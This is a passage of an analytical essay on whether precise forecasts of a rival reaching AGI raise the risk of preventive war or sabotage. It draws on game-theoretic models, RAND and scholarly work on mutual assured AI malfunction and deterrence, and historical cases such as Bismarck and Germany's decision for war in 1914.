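| What the leader knows about the line | Steps it takes | Chance that it crosses the line | Expected value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is at step 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| It is somewhere from step 8 to step 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.14 |
| It could be at any of the 20 steps | 5 | 25% | 0.015 |

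A vague red line holds the leader back, as Hendrycks and Khoja claim. But when the line could be anywhere, there is a one-in-four chance of a conflict that neither side wanted. If both sides know roughly where the line is, it works almost as well as an exact one, so talks that narrow the range could be very useful.

A mild first response would show the leader where the line is but would rarely stop it from crossing. If the penalty for crossing were only 0.05, the leader would be willing to take up to 18 steps, with a 90 per cent chance of crossing the line on the way. Peace would then depend on the leader understanding the warning.

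Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its programme, because it would lose about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. It could steer that state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend resources on protection, and a state that rejected every demand for transparency would reveal its intentions. The race would then be slower and better understood, but that is a weaker result than deterrence.

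Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if the process proved too fast.

The speed of AI progress complicates both deterrence and bargaining. If AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, the rising state can compensate its rival step by step, but neither side has a clear line to enforce. A sudden leap would be easier to recognise, but it might leave little time to respond and cause a shift too large for any concession to offset.

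### How likely deterrence is to work

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction into three premises and estimates how likely each is. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that China is the threatened state.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
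- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that the whole argument holds and that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months.

On the same figures, the other 75 per cent consists of a 30 per cent chance that China never expects to lose its power, a 28 per cent chance that it expects to but fails to cause such a delay, and a chance of about 17 per cent that it acts and the United States refuses to back down. Success, at 25 per cent, is therefore only about one and a half times as likely as a dangerous confrontation.

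These figures are one person's judgement. Raising or lowering all three by ten points gives a range from 15 to 39 per cent. The figures also depend on one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back.

Some of Delaney's doubts are about forecasting. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods can lead to superintelligence, so China might not notice the shift until late. Even if its spies reported accurately on American laboratories, its leaders might misjudge how the new systems would change the balance of power. Other doubts would remain even with a perfect forecast, such as those based on China's fear that an attack on American soil would lead to nuclear war.

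### Denial, punishment and reassurance

A state that is ahead in AI can also try to dissuade its rival from attacking. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller describes three ways. Denial means hardening, hiding or backing up AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. Punishment means threatening retaliation that would outweigh what the rival would gain from attacking. Reassurance means using positive incentives, such as transparency or shared technology, to make peace more attractive.

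In the waiting model, a strike is worth 0.40, and a state that will learn nothing new before it must decide attacks if it thinks the chance of a real rise is above 0.5. If denial or punishment reduced the value of a strike to 0.25, that threshold would rise to 0.75. Reassurance would also raise the threshold to 0.75 if it increased the value of living under a stronger rival from 0.10 to 0.30.

These methods can work against one another. Hiding a programme protects it but also makes the rival's forecast vaguer and possibly more alarming. If the rival's estimate rose from 0.6 to 0.8 because it could no longer see the programme, the rival would attack despite the higher threshold. Hardening can also bring an attack forward, as in the known-date model.

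This is one reason for the disagreement over fortifying AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to remain vulnerable, so that neither dares to race. Mazarr wants both sides to hide, disperse and harden their systems, because he thinks the nuclear peace of the Cold War depended on each side being able to survive an attack and retaliate.

Punishing an attack requires knowing who carried it out, and many attacks on AI projects would be easy to deny. Mueller also expects outsiders to have trouble tracking progress towards AGI precisely. He thinks deterrence depends less on the actual rate of progress than on what leaders believe about it. China's leaders may not want to attack at all, perhaps because they expect to copy American advances and put them to better use.

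### When doubt keeps the peace

So far, a sharp and shared forecast has mostly helped. Work on reassurance, however, suggests that some doubt can help too.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that the gains from dominance might be so large that no penalty the United States accepted beforehand would restrain it. Another is that leaders are replaced, and their aims may change once dominance is within reach. Like Fuerst, Patell and Guest find that spending money to prove good faith achieves little, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one and would spend the money too.

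Patell and Guest are more doubtful than Fuerst about public promises. Other countries can usually punish a state that breaks its word, but they might be unable to punish one with a decisive strategic advantage. Postwar Germany's promises had more force because it still needed its neighbours. Patell and Guest consider stronger guarantees, such as keeping many American AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Even then, an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force.

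They conclude that it is hard to make American promises credible to a rival that is certain of American dominance, but easier if the rival is unsure. Suppose a rival will attack if it sees more than a 50 per cent chance that the United States will threaten its survival, and it thinks the United States would abuse a decisive advantage 90 per cent of the time. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain that advantage, American promises must lower the 90 per cent to 50. If it puts the chance of American dominance at only 64 per cent, the chance of a threat is already about 58 per cent (64 per cent of 90), and promises need only lower the 90 per cent to 78.

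In this example, however, doubt makes the forecast less alarming on average as well as less precise, and the lower average is why a smaller promise is enough. Imprecision has a separate effect only if the rival can use the time to learn more, for instance by watching whether American restraint lasts.

Dong studies a different kind of doubt, in which a state may not know whether its rival is stalling negotiations while it gains strength or has a genuine reason for the delay. In Dong's model, a rising rival benefits from delay, while one that is not rising would rather settle at once. Either may face delays it cannot control.

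Using Dong's illustrative values, suppose that a rising rival's payoff from war would increase from 0.35 to 0.75. A state that always knows the cause of a delay will tolerate a genuine one if it puts the chance that its rival is rising below 50 per cent, while a state that cannot tell the cause will tolerate a delay only if its estimate is below about 31 per cent. Between 31 and 50 per cent, doubt makes war more likely because the state attacks after a delay that it might otherwise have recognised as genuine.

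Dong finds that when the estimate is below 31 per cent, doubt about the cause of the delay can reduce the risk of war, but the effect is weak. In the equilibrium used for the comparison, no war happens at these low estimates whether or not the state knows the cause. Doubt mainly lets a rising rival complete its rise undisturbed.

This tolerance does not last. Suppose a rising rival always stalls and has a 20 per cent chance of visibly completing its rise in each round of talks, while a rival that is not rising is delayed for innocent reasons 45 per cent of the time. A state that starts with a 10 per cent estimate that its rival is rising should raise it to 16 per cent after one delay, 26 after two, 38 after three and 53 after four.

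Dong compares two of Japan's negotiations. In August 1903, Japan began talks with Russia over Manchuria. Russian diplomats blamed their slow replies on bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holidays. Japan tolerated the delays for months, then decided that Russia was using the time to build up its forces and went to war in 1904. In January 1915, Japan presented China with 21 demands. China's foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, drew out the talks by citing his health and the need to consult the president, while other Chinese diplomats secretly sought support abroad. Japan thought China unlikely to become stronger and kept talking. By May, British and American opposition had forced Japan to scale back its demands.

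The two cases fit the model, but they differ in many other ways, including the rival's strength and the world war under way in 1915. Japan kept the peace in 1915 because it misjudged China, and it got a worse settlement as a result. A declining state that understood this would have less reason to tolerate the next delay.

### When both sides see the danger and sabotage anyway

Root's (2026) analysis for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful. Root models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. In the model, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but if the game is played only once, both sides sabotage each other in equilibrium.

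Suppose, using different numbers from Root's, that each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state knows these payoffs and still chooses sabotage. A sharper forecast of the other's progress would not change that choice, because it results from the incentives and not from a lack of information.

This is a serious challenge to mutual assured AI malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary. Such a threat can't work in a one-shot game, because neither state can wait to see what the other does before deciding. Root finds that repeating the game makes competition and instability worse, although repetition often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate, since each can punish the other later. "Wonder weapons" made possible by AGI and the option of a pre-emptive strike also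 make competition and instability worse.

Root also considers dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, or systems that do not act as their developers intend. These shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. In the illustrative game, suppose that any sabotage also raises the risk of a disaster, which lowers each state's payoff by 1.5. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so neither has a reason to break a cooperative arrangement.

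Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium, because a state that expects sabotage gets 0.5 by sabotaging too and −0.5 by holding back. Each state would therefore cooperate only if it expected the other to cooperate. For that, both governments would need to take the shared danger seriously and know that the other did too. They would not learn whether the other government takes the danger seriously from a precise forecast of who will reach AGI first.

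## The case that other factors outweigh forecast precision

A government can know exactly when a rival will overtake it and still have no attack worth making, because an attack might fail or do the government more harm than the decline it would prevent. On the sceptical view, the decision to strike usually depends on these risks, and a more or less precise forecast rarely changes it.

Mueller divides the path from AI competition to war into two steps. Competition must give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence must then fail, meaning that leaders decide an attack is a good idea despite its likely consequences. His chapter for Kreps and colleagues notes that discussions of AI often concentrate on the motive. A forecast of a power shift also mainly affects the motive, since it can make leaders want a war without improving their chances of winning.

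### What leaders would have to believe

The most direct study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND. They supposed that rapid progress towards AGI would continue and asked what that would mean politically. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

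- the characteristics of the expected power shift
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect of excessive demands once it is stronger.

Forecast precision is only one part of the first variable, which also includes the size, speed and duration of the shift. Burdette and Demelash think the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from getting there first. These beliefs make a forecast alarming but reveal little about how sure of it leaders are, although believing something presumably involves some confidence in it.

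Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the danger depends largely on how quickly AI spreads through economies and armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a state that falls behind may feel it has time to catch up. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and military power changes very quickly, an attack becomes more likely. Clark sees an awkward choice for government advisers, because leaders who understand how powerful AI may become could be more willing to attack than leaders who have never thought about it.

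Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their description of leaders who might "roll the iron dice" suggests why. Such leaders would have to believe that the shift in power was decisive and irrevocable, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war that destroyed them anyway. If a leader had an even chance of holding each belief and the four were independent, the leader would hold all four about 6 per cent of the time.

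That figure is only an illustration, and the beliefs are probably correlated. A leader convinced that AGI would be decisive may also think the worst of the rival about to build it. The low probability is also a judgement, since there has been no AGI race to check it against.

### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This may seem odd, because a state facing a rival's monopoly has more to lose than a monopolist, which may only have to share its advantage if it fails to act.

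Their variables suggest an explanation. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must attack before anyone knows what AGI can do, and its leaders may not take the technology seriously. A state that already has AGI has seen it work. If AGI has also improved its weapons, defences or ability to disrupt an enemy's systems, it may lose less in an attack and be more likely to succeed.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a monopolist values its position at 0.90 if the rival never catches up and 0.50 if it does, and that a strike is worth 0.60. The monopolist should attack if it thinks the chance of the rival catching up is above 0.75. A state trying to prevent a monopoly might lose more if the rival succeeds, expecting 0.70 if the rival fails and only 0.10 if it succeeds. But if its strike is worth 0.05, it should not attack even when it is certain the rival will succeed.

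However, this finding does not separate the quality of an attack from the quality of the forecast. The monopolist also has a much more precise forecast, because it no longer has to guess whether AGI is possible or what it does. A supporter of the last-moment argument could read the same result as evidence that better knowledge leads to attacks.

### Nuclear weapons after AGI

An attack can be most dangerous for the attacker when the rival has nuclear weapons, and Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not change this. He says nuclear weapons transformed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is 7 per cent the size of America's, but its arsenal makes it very hard to invade. America's enormous military advantage has also given it no noticeable ability to stop North Korea's weapons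 programme.

A state could escape this mutual vulnerability only by using AGI to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or to build an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps going right, and nobody could test it under real conditions. With 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, such an attack would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. That number is illustrative, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the real probability. The rival could also respond by adding decoys or changing how it bases and delivers its weapons.

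If he is right, the case for a preventive strike is weaker for two reasons. A rival with AGI could not safely invade another nuclear power or easily coerce it on vital matters, so being overtaken would be less disastrous than leaders might fear. A strike would also remain very dangerous. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win by strength alone, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk. A state that considered its AI programme vital could keep accepting more risk even after a successful attack on the programme.

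Fearon also objects to discussions in which AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. That assumption lets people imagine endless threats with no defence against them, and the only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, immediately. A forecast with no limit on the worst outcome can justify an attack almost regardless of the probabilities it assigns. Showing leaders that the worst outcome has limits might prevent more strikes than telling them when AGI will arrive.

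Fearon's argument does not cover every possible war. AGI could still help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. He thinks short timelines could be more destabilising because people might panic. He also expects states to build up their nuclear forces if their ability to retaliate seems to be weakening, which has its own dangers. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI will break the system of deterrence that has prevented war between superpowers for 70 years.

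Leaders may also disagree with Fearon, and they will act on what they believe. Brundage warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon guesses that a premeditated nuclear first strike would remain unlikely even then, and that the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. A war that began this way would be pre-emptive rather than preventive.

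### Bismarck's objection to a successful war

A strike can succeed and still leave the attacker less safe. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) draws this argument from Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia and then the German Empire from 1862 to 1890. Bismarck fought Denmark, Austria and France to unify Germany, but he repeatedly refused to attack a rival merely because it was growing stronger.

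France recovered quickly from its defeat of 1871. It paid its war indemnity early and planned an army reorganisation that General Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, expected to add 144,000 soldiers. Moltke concluded that France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that this war would kill 100,000 more Germans than one fought soon. In the spring of 1875 he urged a preventive war.

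Bismarck also feared French intentions, and he did not dispute that Germany would win. But talk of an attack had alarmed the other powers. The British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, told his foreign secretary to explore an alliance with Russia, and perhaps Austria and Italy, to contain Germany. Bismarck later wrote that the other powers had accepted the new Germany only because its policy had been peaceful since unification, and that they would have seen an attack on France as an abuse of German power.

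German leaders debated preventive war again in 1887, with Russia as the main target. Many German officials thought that their army's advantage would peak in 1888 and then shrink. In November 1887, Moltke and his deputy, General Waldersee, called for an attack during the coming winter, and they later pressed the emperor without Bismarck present. Bismarck again agreed about the danger but refused. He told the future Kaiser William II that even a successful war would leave Germany between two defeated states of great potential strength, with Russia full of hatred and a desire for revenge.

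These cases are good evidence for the sceptical position. Bismarck and his generals largely agreed on the threat, and Moltke's 1875 forecast included a date and an estimate of the lives at stake, but they disagreed about whether victory would make Germany safer. The forecast, though precise, was also wrong, since France did not start a war in 1877.

But Bismarck stood almost alone, and a forecast with a specific date was his opponents' best argument. A chancellor with less authority might have lost the debate. No one can show that he chose correctly, because nobody can observe the war he prevented. William complained in January 1888 that he would have to face the consequences of the delay later.

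Silverstone thinks the problem is general, because a preventive attacker claims self-defence against a state that poses no immediate threat. Other countries may unite against the attacker, and the defeated state has a strong reason to rebuild. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, made the same point about Iran. He thought an attack would delay its nuclear programme by no more than one or two years, and he told President Bush in 2007 that it would guarantee that Iran developed nuclear weapons. Silverstone allows one exception, the complete annihilation of the enemy, and he does not claim that the United States would face the kind of coalition that Bismarck feared.

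### When no forecast leads to a strike

These objections can change the decision in the waiting model, where peace is worth 0.70 if the feared rise never comes and 0.10 if the rival overtakes the state, and a strike today is worth 0.40. Suppose that this 0.40 comes from an 80 per cent chance of a military victory worth 0.55 and a 20 per cent chance of a defeat worth −0.20. If victory turned other countries against the attacker, so that it was worth only 0.15, the strike would be worth 0.08. The attacker would then do better to be overtaken, which is worth 0.10, even though its chance of winning is still 80 per cent.

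The table shows how sure the state must be that the rise is real before it attacks today, as the values of an early and a late strike fall together. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Strike today | Late strike | Threshold if it learns nothing in time | Threshold if it learns in time | Most that learning in time is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
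| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | Never strikes | Never strikes | 0 |

In the last row, a state that is certain it will be overtaken gets 0.10 by accepting this and 0.05 by attacking, so no forecast, however precise or alarming, leads to a strike. Learning stops being useful even earlier, once the late strike is worth less than 0.10.

In the third row, where a strike has poor but not hopeless prospects, the forecast still matters a great deal. The state attacks only if it puts the chance of a real rise above 92 per cent, so only a government that is both alarmed and nearly certain will strike.

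Fearon's argument affects both sides of this comparison. Suppose nuclear weapons reduce the value of a strike from 0.40 to 0.25 and, by protecting the state, raise the value of living under a stronger rival from 0.10 to 0.30. Either change alone would still allow a strike if the state were sure enough that its rival would rise, but with both changes the state would not strike even if it were certain.

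The result reverses if leaders think being overtaken would be far worse than a war. If the leader in the last row instead values the rival's rule at −2 and has no chance to learn more, the leader strikes when the estimate is above 0.24. If the truth will emerge in time, the threshold rises to 0.87. Precision then matters over a wider range than in any row of the table, even though the strike is as bad as before. The sceptical case therefore depends both on war being damaging and on leaders believing they could live with the outcome they fear, which is why Fearon's claim about mutual vulnerability matters so much to it.

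### Doubt about what AGI would do

Governments disagree about what that outcome would be. Karl Mueller's RAND paper *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons to identify what might lead states to attack a rival's AI programme. He lists four kinds of power that enthusiasts expect from AGI: unstoppable military and cyber attacks, defences that even a large nuclear strike could not penetrate, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate an enemy's political system.

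Mueller thinks uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. Mazarr describes both effects in his criticism of mutual assured AI malfunction. He fears a war over ambiguous signs, but also doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify one.

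In the unknown-date model, a vague forecast brought an attack forward when the expected date was near and could prevent one when the date was distant. Both effects were large. A historian who averaged the two kinds of case might therefore find no relationship between precision and war, even though precision had changed the decision in many of them.

How much a state would lose by acting may help explain which effect is stronger. A state that needs to be 92 per cent sure before it attacks will hold back under almost any real uncertainty about AGI, while one that could act with much smaller losses may do so on a suspicion.

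### Cheap and deniable attacks

Most of the sceptical case concerns open war. A state can also try to slow a rival through covert sabotage or a limited cyberattack, and Mueller points out that some attacks on AI projects would need very little investment. Defences that only make success unlikely may not deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by failing. Preventing such attacks then depends more on his other two strategies, punishment and reassurance.

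Hendrycks and Khoja argue that military cyber units need little reason to prepare attacks on AI data centres, because preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is their job even when the stakes are low. These preparations need not lead to an attack, but they would let a government act quickly if its estimate of the danger rose.

Suppose limited sabotage carries a penalty of 0.05 for a state, whether or not the rival's rise is real. If the rise is real, sabotage slows it and improves the state's outcome from 0.10 to 0.30, before the penalty. A state that will learn nothing more should act if it puts the chance of a real rise above 0.25. If it will learn the truth in time to act later, and later sabotage would still improve the outcome to 0.25, it should act today only if its estimate is above 0.5. Precision therefore matters when the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.5, even for a state that would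 never start an open war.

Sabotage is less attractive if it can escalate. Suppose it sometimes leads to an open war worth 0.05 to the state. A state that will learn nothing more and puts the chance of a real rise at 0.4 should then act only if the risk of escalation is below about 7 per cent. If it puts that chance at 0.9, it should accept a risk of up to about 54 per cent. As Mueller notes, the reaction to an attack will depend heavily on how destructive it is and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. A deniable operation may therefore look safe to a government that would never choose a war, and a confident forecast could persuade that government to run a large risk of starting one.

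## Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941: dated forecasts that ended in war

German leaders in July 1914 ran a large risk of a general war, and Japanese leaders in 1941 chose war outright. In both countries, those who wanted to act could say roughly when their position would become much worse. These are two of the best-known cases in which war followed a dated forecast, and they allow some test of whether the date itself made a difference.

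### Russia's army and the year 1917

Before 1914 Russia was reforming its army and modernising its railways. German leaders expected the work to be complete by 1917 (Jack Levy, *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions*, 2011). Jack Snyder's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (Good Authority, 2014) puts the expected growth in Russian military power at 40 per cent over three years.

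German generals expected to remain strong enough to defeat Russia alone for some years. Their worry was a war against Russia and its ally France together, which they thought Germany might no longer win once 1917 came. Their forecast was therefore firm about the date but much less certain about the outcome of a war.

The shift was also smaller than a 40 per cent increase suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that Germany and Austria-Hungary have 100 units of strength, France has 40 and Russia has 60, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. Germany's chance is then 50 per cent, and it falls to about 45 per cent if Russia grows to 84 and nobody else changes.

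In the two-period model of the commitment problem, a state with an even chance of winning never fights, because its rival can always concede enough today to keep the peace. In the longer model, where war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period, the state's decline leads to war only if at least 12 more periods remain. A sharp forecast of a moderate shift could thus justify war to leaders who expected the shift's effects to last a very long time. It could also justify war to leaders who thought war was coming anyway.

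### The War Council of December 1912

On 8 December 1912, after a sharp warning from Britain, Emperor William II called his military chiefs to a meeting that historians call the War Council. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff and a nephew of the general who had urged war in 1875, argued that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. The navy was not ready, so the emperor reluctantly agreed to wait.

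Moltke made this argument at the 1912 meeting, before Russia adopted the programme due for completion in 1917, so he was predicting a decline but not its date.

Leaders who believe that war is unavoidable compare war now with war later, rather than with peace. Suppose that victory is worth 1 to a state and defeat 0, that war does it damage worth 0.2 either way, and that a lasting peace is worth 0.50. If its chance of winning is 0.50 now and will be 0.45 later, war now is worth 0.30 and war later 0.25. A state that is certain to fight eventually does better to fight now, and would even if its chance of winning were going to fall by only one percentage point. If it thinks a later war is less than 80 per cent likely, it does better to keep the peace. Doubling the damage to 0.4 raises that threshold only to about 89 per cent, so even leaders who expect a terrible war may choose it if they are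 nearly certain that it will come.

Moltke was certain that there would be a war but not that Germany would win it. In a memorandum of 28 July 1914, he wrote that it would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. According to his adjutant, he also predicted that Britain would join in and said that nobody knew how the war would end.

Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the civilian head of government, is harder to interpret. The historian Fritz Fischer, whose books of the 1960s argued that Germany was mainly responsible for the war, claimed that Bethmann came to support an energetic pro-war policy within days of the War Council. Marc Trachtenberg disputes this in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the war's origins. Fischer relied on the emperor's remark that Bethmann had grown used to the idea of an armed conflict, and on a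 memorandum that Bethmann wrote on 14 December. But in it, Bethmann called the army and navy proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and insisted that nobody should promote them in the press.

### What Jagow concluded from Russian weakness

On 18 July 1914, almost three weeks after the assassination of the Austrian archduke in Sarajevo, Gottfried von Jagow wrote to Germany's ambassador in London. Jagow, who ran the German Foreign Office, said that Russia was not yet ready to strike but would be prepared to fight in a few years. Fischer presented the letter as an argument for fighting Russia while it was weak. Trachtenberg points out that Jagow instead concluded that Russia would want to avoid war because it was not ready, so Austria might be able to fight Serbia without Russia joining in.

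Jagow's forecast was only loosely dated, and it could encourage Germany to take risks even if he didn't want a general war. Suppose a local war is worth 0.70 to Germany, a general war 0.30, and restraining Austria 0.50 if Russia is not growing. Germany should then support an Austrian attack only if it thinks the chance of Russia staying out is above 50 per cent. If Russia's growth reduces the value of restraint to 0.45, an estimate above 37.5 per cent is enough. Russia's present weakness is also a reason to raise that estimate.

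This reasoning is risky because the rival may fight despite its weakness. Russia and France decided to fight in 1914 rather than wait for the Russian programme to finish.

### How far the forecast drove the decision

Fischer thought German leaders decided in early July to use the assassination to start a war against France and Russia. He also argued that the ruling classes hoped a war would resolve growing social tensions at home. If that hope was their main reason for war, the Russian programme mattered less, since Germany would have had the same tensions whatever Russia did.

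Trachtenberg finds no proof in Fischer's book that German leaders decided on a European war in early July. According to a diary entry for 5 July, they generally thought that Russia would not join in if Austria moved quickly. Trachtenberg also objects that Fischer used evidence selectively. To show that the government welcomed the war, Fischer quoted a diary in which an admiral called the mood "brilliant". But on 30 July Bethmann said that most governments and nations were peaceable and that control had been lost.

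The historian Stephen Schuker defends Fischer in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, arguing that Fischer's readings of the documents are usually convincing and that Trachtenberg greatly exaggerates the problems with them. The political scientist Dale Copeland puts even more weight on preventive reasoning. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because 1914 was a good opportunity, and perhaps the last, to fight before Russia became too strong.

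Trachtenberg accepts that the war was preventive for Germany, but he objects to treating this as proof that Germany was mainly responsible, because he finds similar thinking in France and Russia. Opinion on responsibility has moved somewhat in his direction. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, writes that the belief in full German responsibility took hold within weeks of the invasion of Belgium and is only now eroding, almost a century later.

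For forecast precision, the important disagreement is whether fear of Russia's growth made German leaders want a general war or only made them willing to risk one. Copeland's account supports the view that they wanted one. The evidence that leaders hoped to keep the war local supports the weaker view, at least for the first weeks of the crisis, because it is hard to explain if they had already settled on a European war. Levy is cautious about the word "preventive" for a similar reason, since he knows of no war in which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

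Schuker also questions the forecast, because German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. He thinks they were reacting to a hypothetical threat at an indefinite future time. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, replies that German fears do not look unreasonable to a scholar of international relations.

Both may be right, because Germany's forecast was precise about the Russian army but vague about how Russia would use it. If Russia was 90 per cent likely to complete its programme and 50 per cent likely to turn on Germany afterwards, the chance of a "real" rise in the waiting model was 45 per cent, too low to justify a strike even for a state that would learn nothing more by waiting. A leader who took Russian hostility for granted would put the chance at 90 per cent and attack at once. The date in the forecast could make this second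 estimate seem more reliable than it was.

### Why the war came three years early

The known-date model predicts that Germany would have waited until just before 1917, but it went to war in August 1914. Its advantage may already have been shrinking fast enough to make an earlier strike worthwhile, but historians would need to show that German leaders weighed striking early against waiting. Moltke had wanted war in 1912, and he would have preferred an early war whether Russia was due to finish its rearmament in 1916 or 1918.

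Germany also feared losing its ally Austria, whose decline had no forecast date. In November 1912 Bethmann told representatives of the German states that if Austria had to fight for its position as a great power, Germany must support it, to avoid fighting later with only a weakened Austria at its side. Austria's influence in the Balkans was falling, and the assassination led to a crisis in which Austria had its own reasons to fight. A German government that waited until 1916 could not count on another such crisis.

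By late July Germany also faced a much shorter deadline. Its plan for a two-front war required it to defeat France before Russia finished assembling its army. Trachtenberg stresses that Bethmann understood this, and that a Russian general mobilisation would therefore lead more or less automatically to war. Once Russia had mobilised, each day of delay reduced Germany's chances. This part of the decision was closer to pre-emption than prevention, though Levy notes that German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, which helped them blame Russia.

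The 1917 date therefore helps to explain why leaders accepted the risk of a general war, but the assassination and the mobilisations determined when the war began.

The Russian programme also gives little reason to expect states to negotiate over a shift they can foresee. The governments could all see it coming but did not use the time to settle their dispute over the Balkans. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little attention they gave to the terms of a possible settlement during the crisis. Germany showed no real interest in a political solution until the very end, and neither Russia nor France thought seriously about a way to punish Serbia that would leave it independent. He explains the German delay partly as bargaining, since the danger of war might push the other side to compromise.

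### How 1914 could suit everyone

In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why all the continental European great powers thought 1914 a favourable year for war. If two sides agree about how their chances are changing, they cannot both do better by fighting now rather than later, because one side's loss is the other's gain. Yet Russia did not put off war, even though its army was growing.

Snyder's account for Good Authority gives several reasons. States built up their armed forces in bursts, so each could be rising one year and declining the next. As the alliances hardened, leaders stopped comparing war with peace and asked only whether their chances would be better sooner or later. All the continental powers also planned to attack at once, although Snyder thinks each would have done better on the defensive. Two opponents cannot both be right that attacking gives them a 60 per cent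 chance of victory.

The alliances also caused disagreement. In 1914, unlike in earlier crises, France and Russia were militarily prepared and had promised to support each other unconditionally. Each worried that it might have to face Germany alone next time. They also feared that if they held back, Germany and Austria would disarm Serbia, win new Balkan allies and tighten their control over the Turkish Straits, through which much of Russia's trade passed.

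A small model with illustrative numbers shows how both sides could accept the same forecast of Russia's army and still want to fight early. Germany has a 50 per cent chance of winning in 1914 against France and Russia together. In 1917 it would have a 35 per cent chance against both and an 80 per cent chance against either one alone.

| Chance that France and Russia fight together in 1917 | Germany's chance of winning in 1917 | Side that would rather fight in 1914 |
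|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | Germany |
| 67% | 50% | Neither |
| 50% | 58% | France and Russia |

If German leaders expect the alliance to hold and French and Russian leaders fear that it won't, both sides prefer war in 1914 to waiting. If they all agreed on the odds that it would hold, at least one side would do as well or better by waiting. Observers could forecast the Russian army precisely by counting soldiers and railway lines, but nobody could measure how loyal an ally would be three years later. In the model, this is enough to cancel the calming effect of a shared military forecast.

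Snyder also draws on domestic politics. *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a notice from SIWPS, his institute at Columbia University, summarises his explanation as how alliance anxieties and domestic conditions shaped each power's calculations. Snyder considers the case evidence of the limits of bargaining theory. The model above suggests that doubts about allies can explain part of the paradox within that theory, but the model cannot explain why leaders on each side held the beliefs that favoured war.

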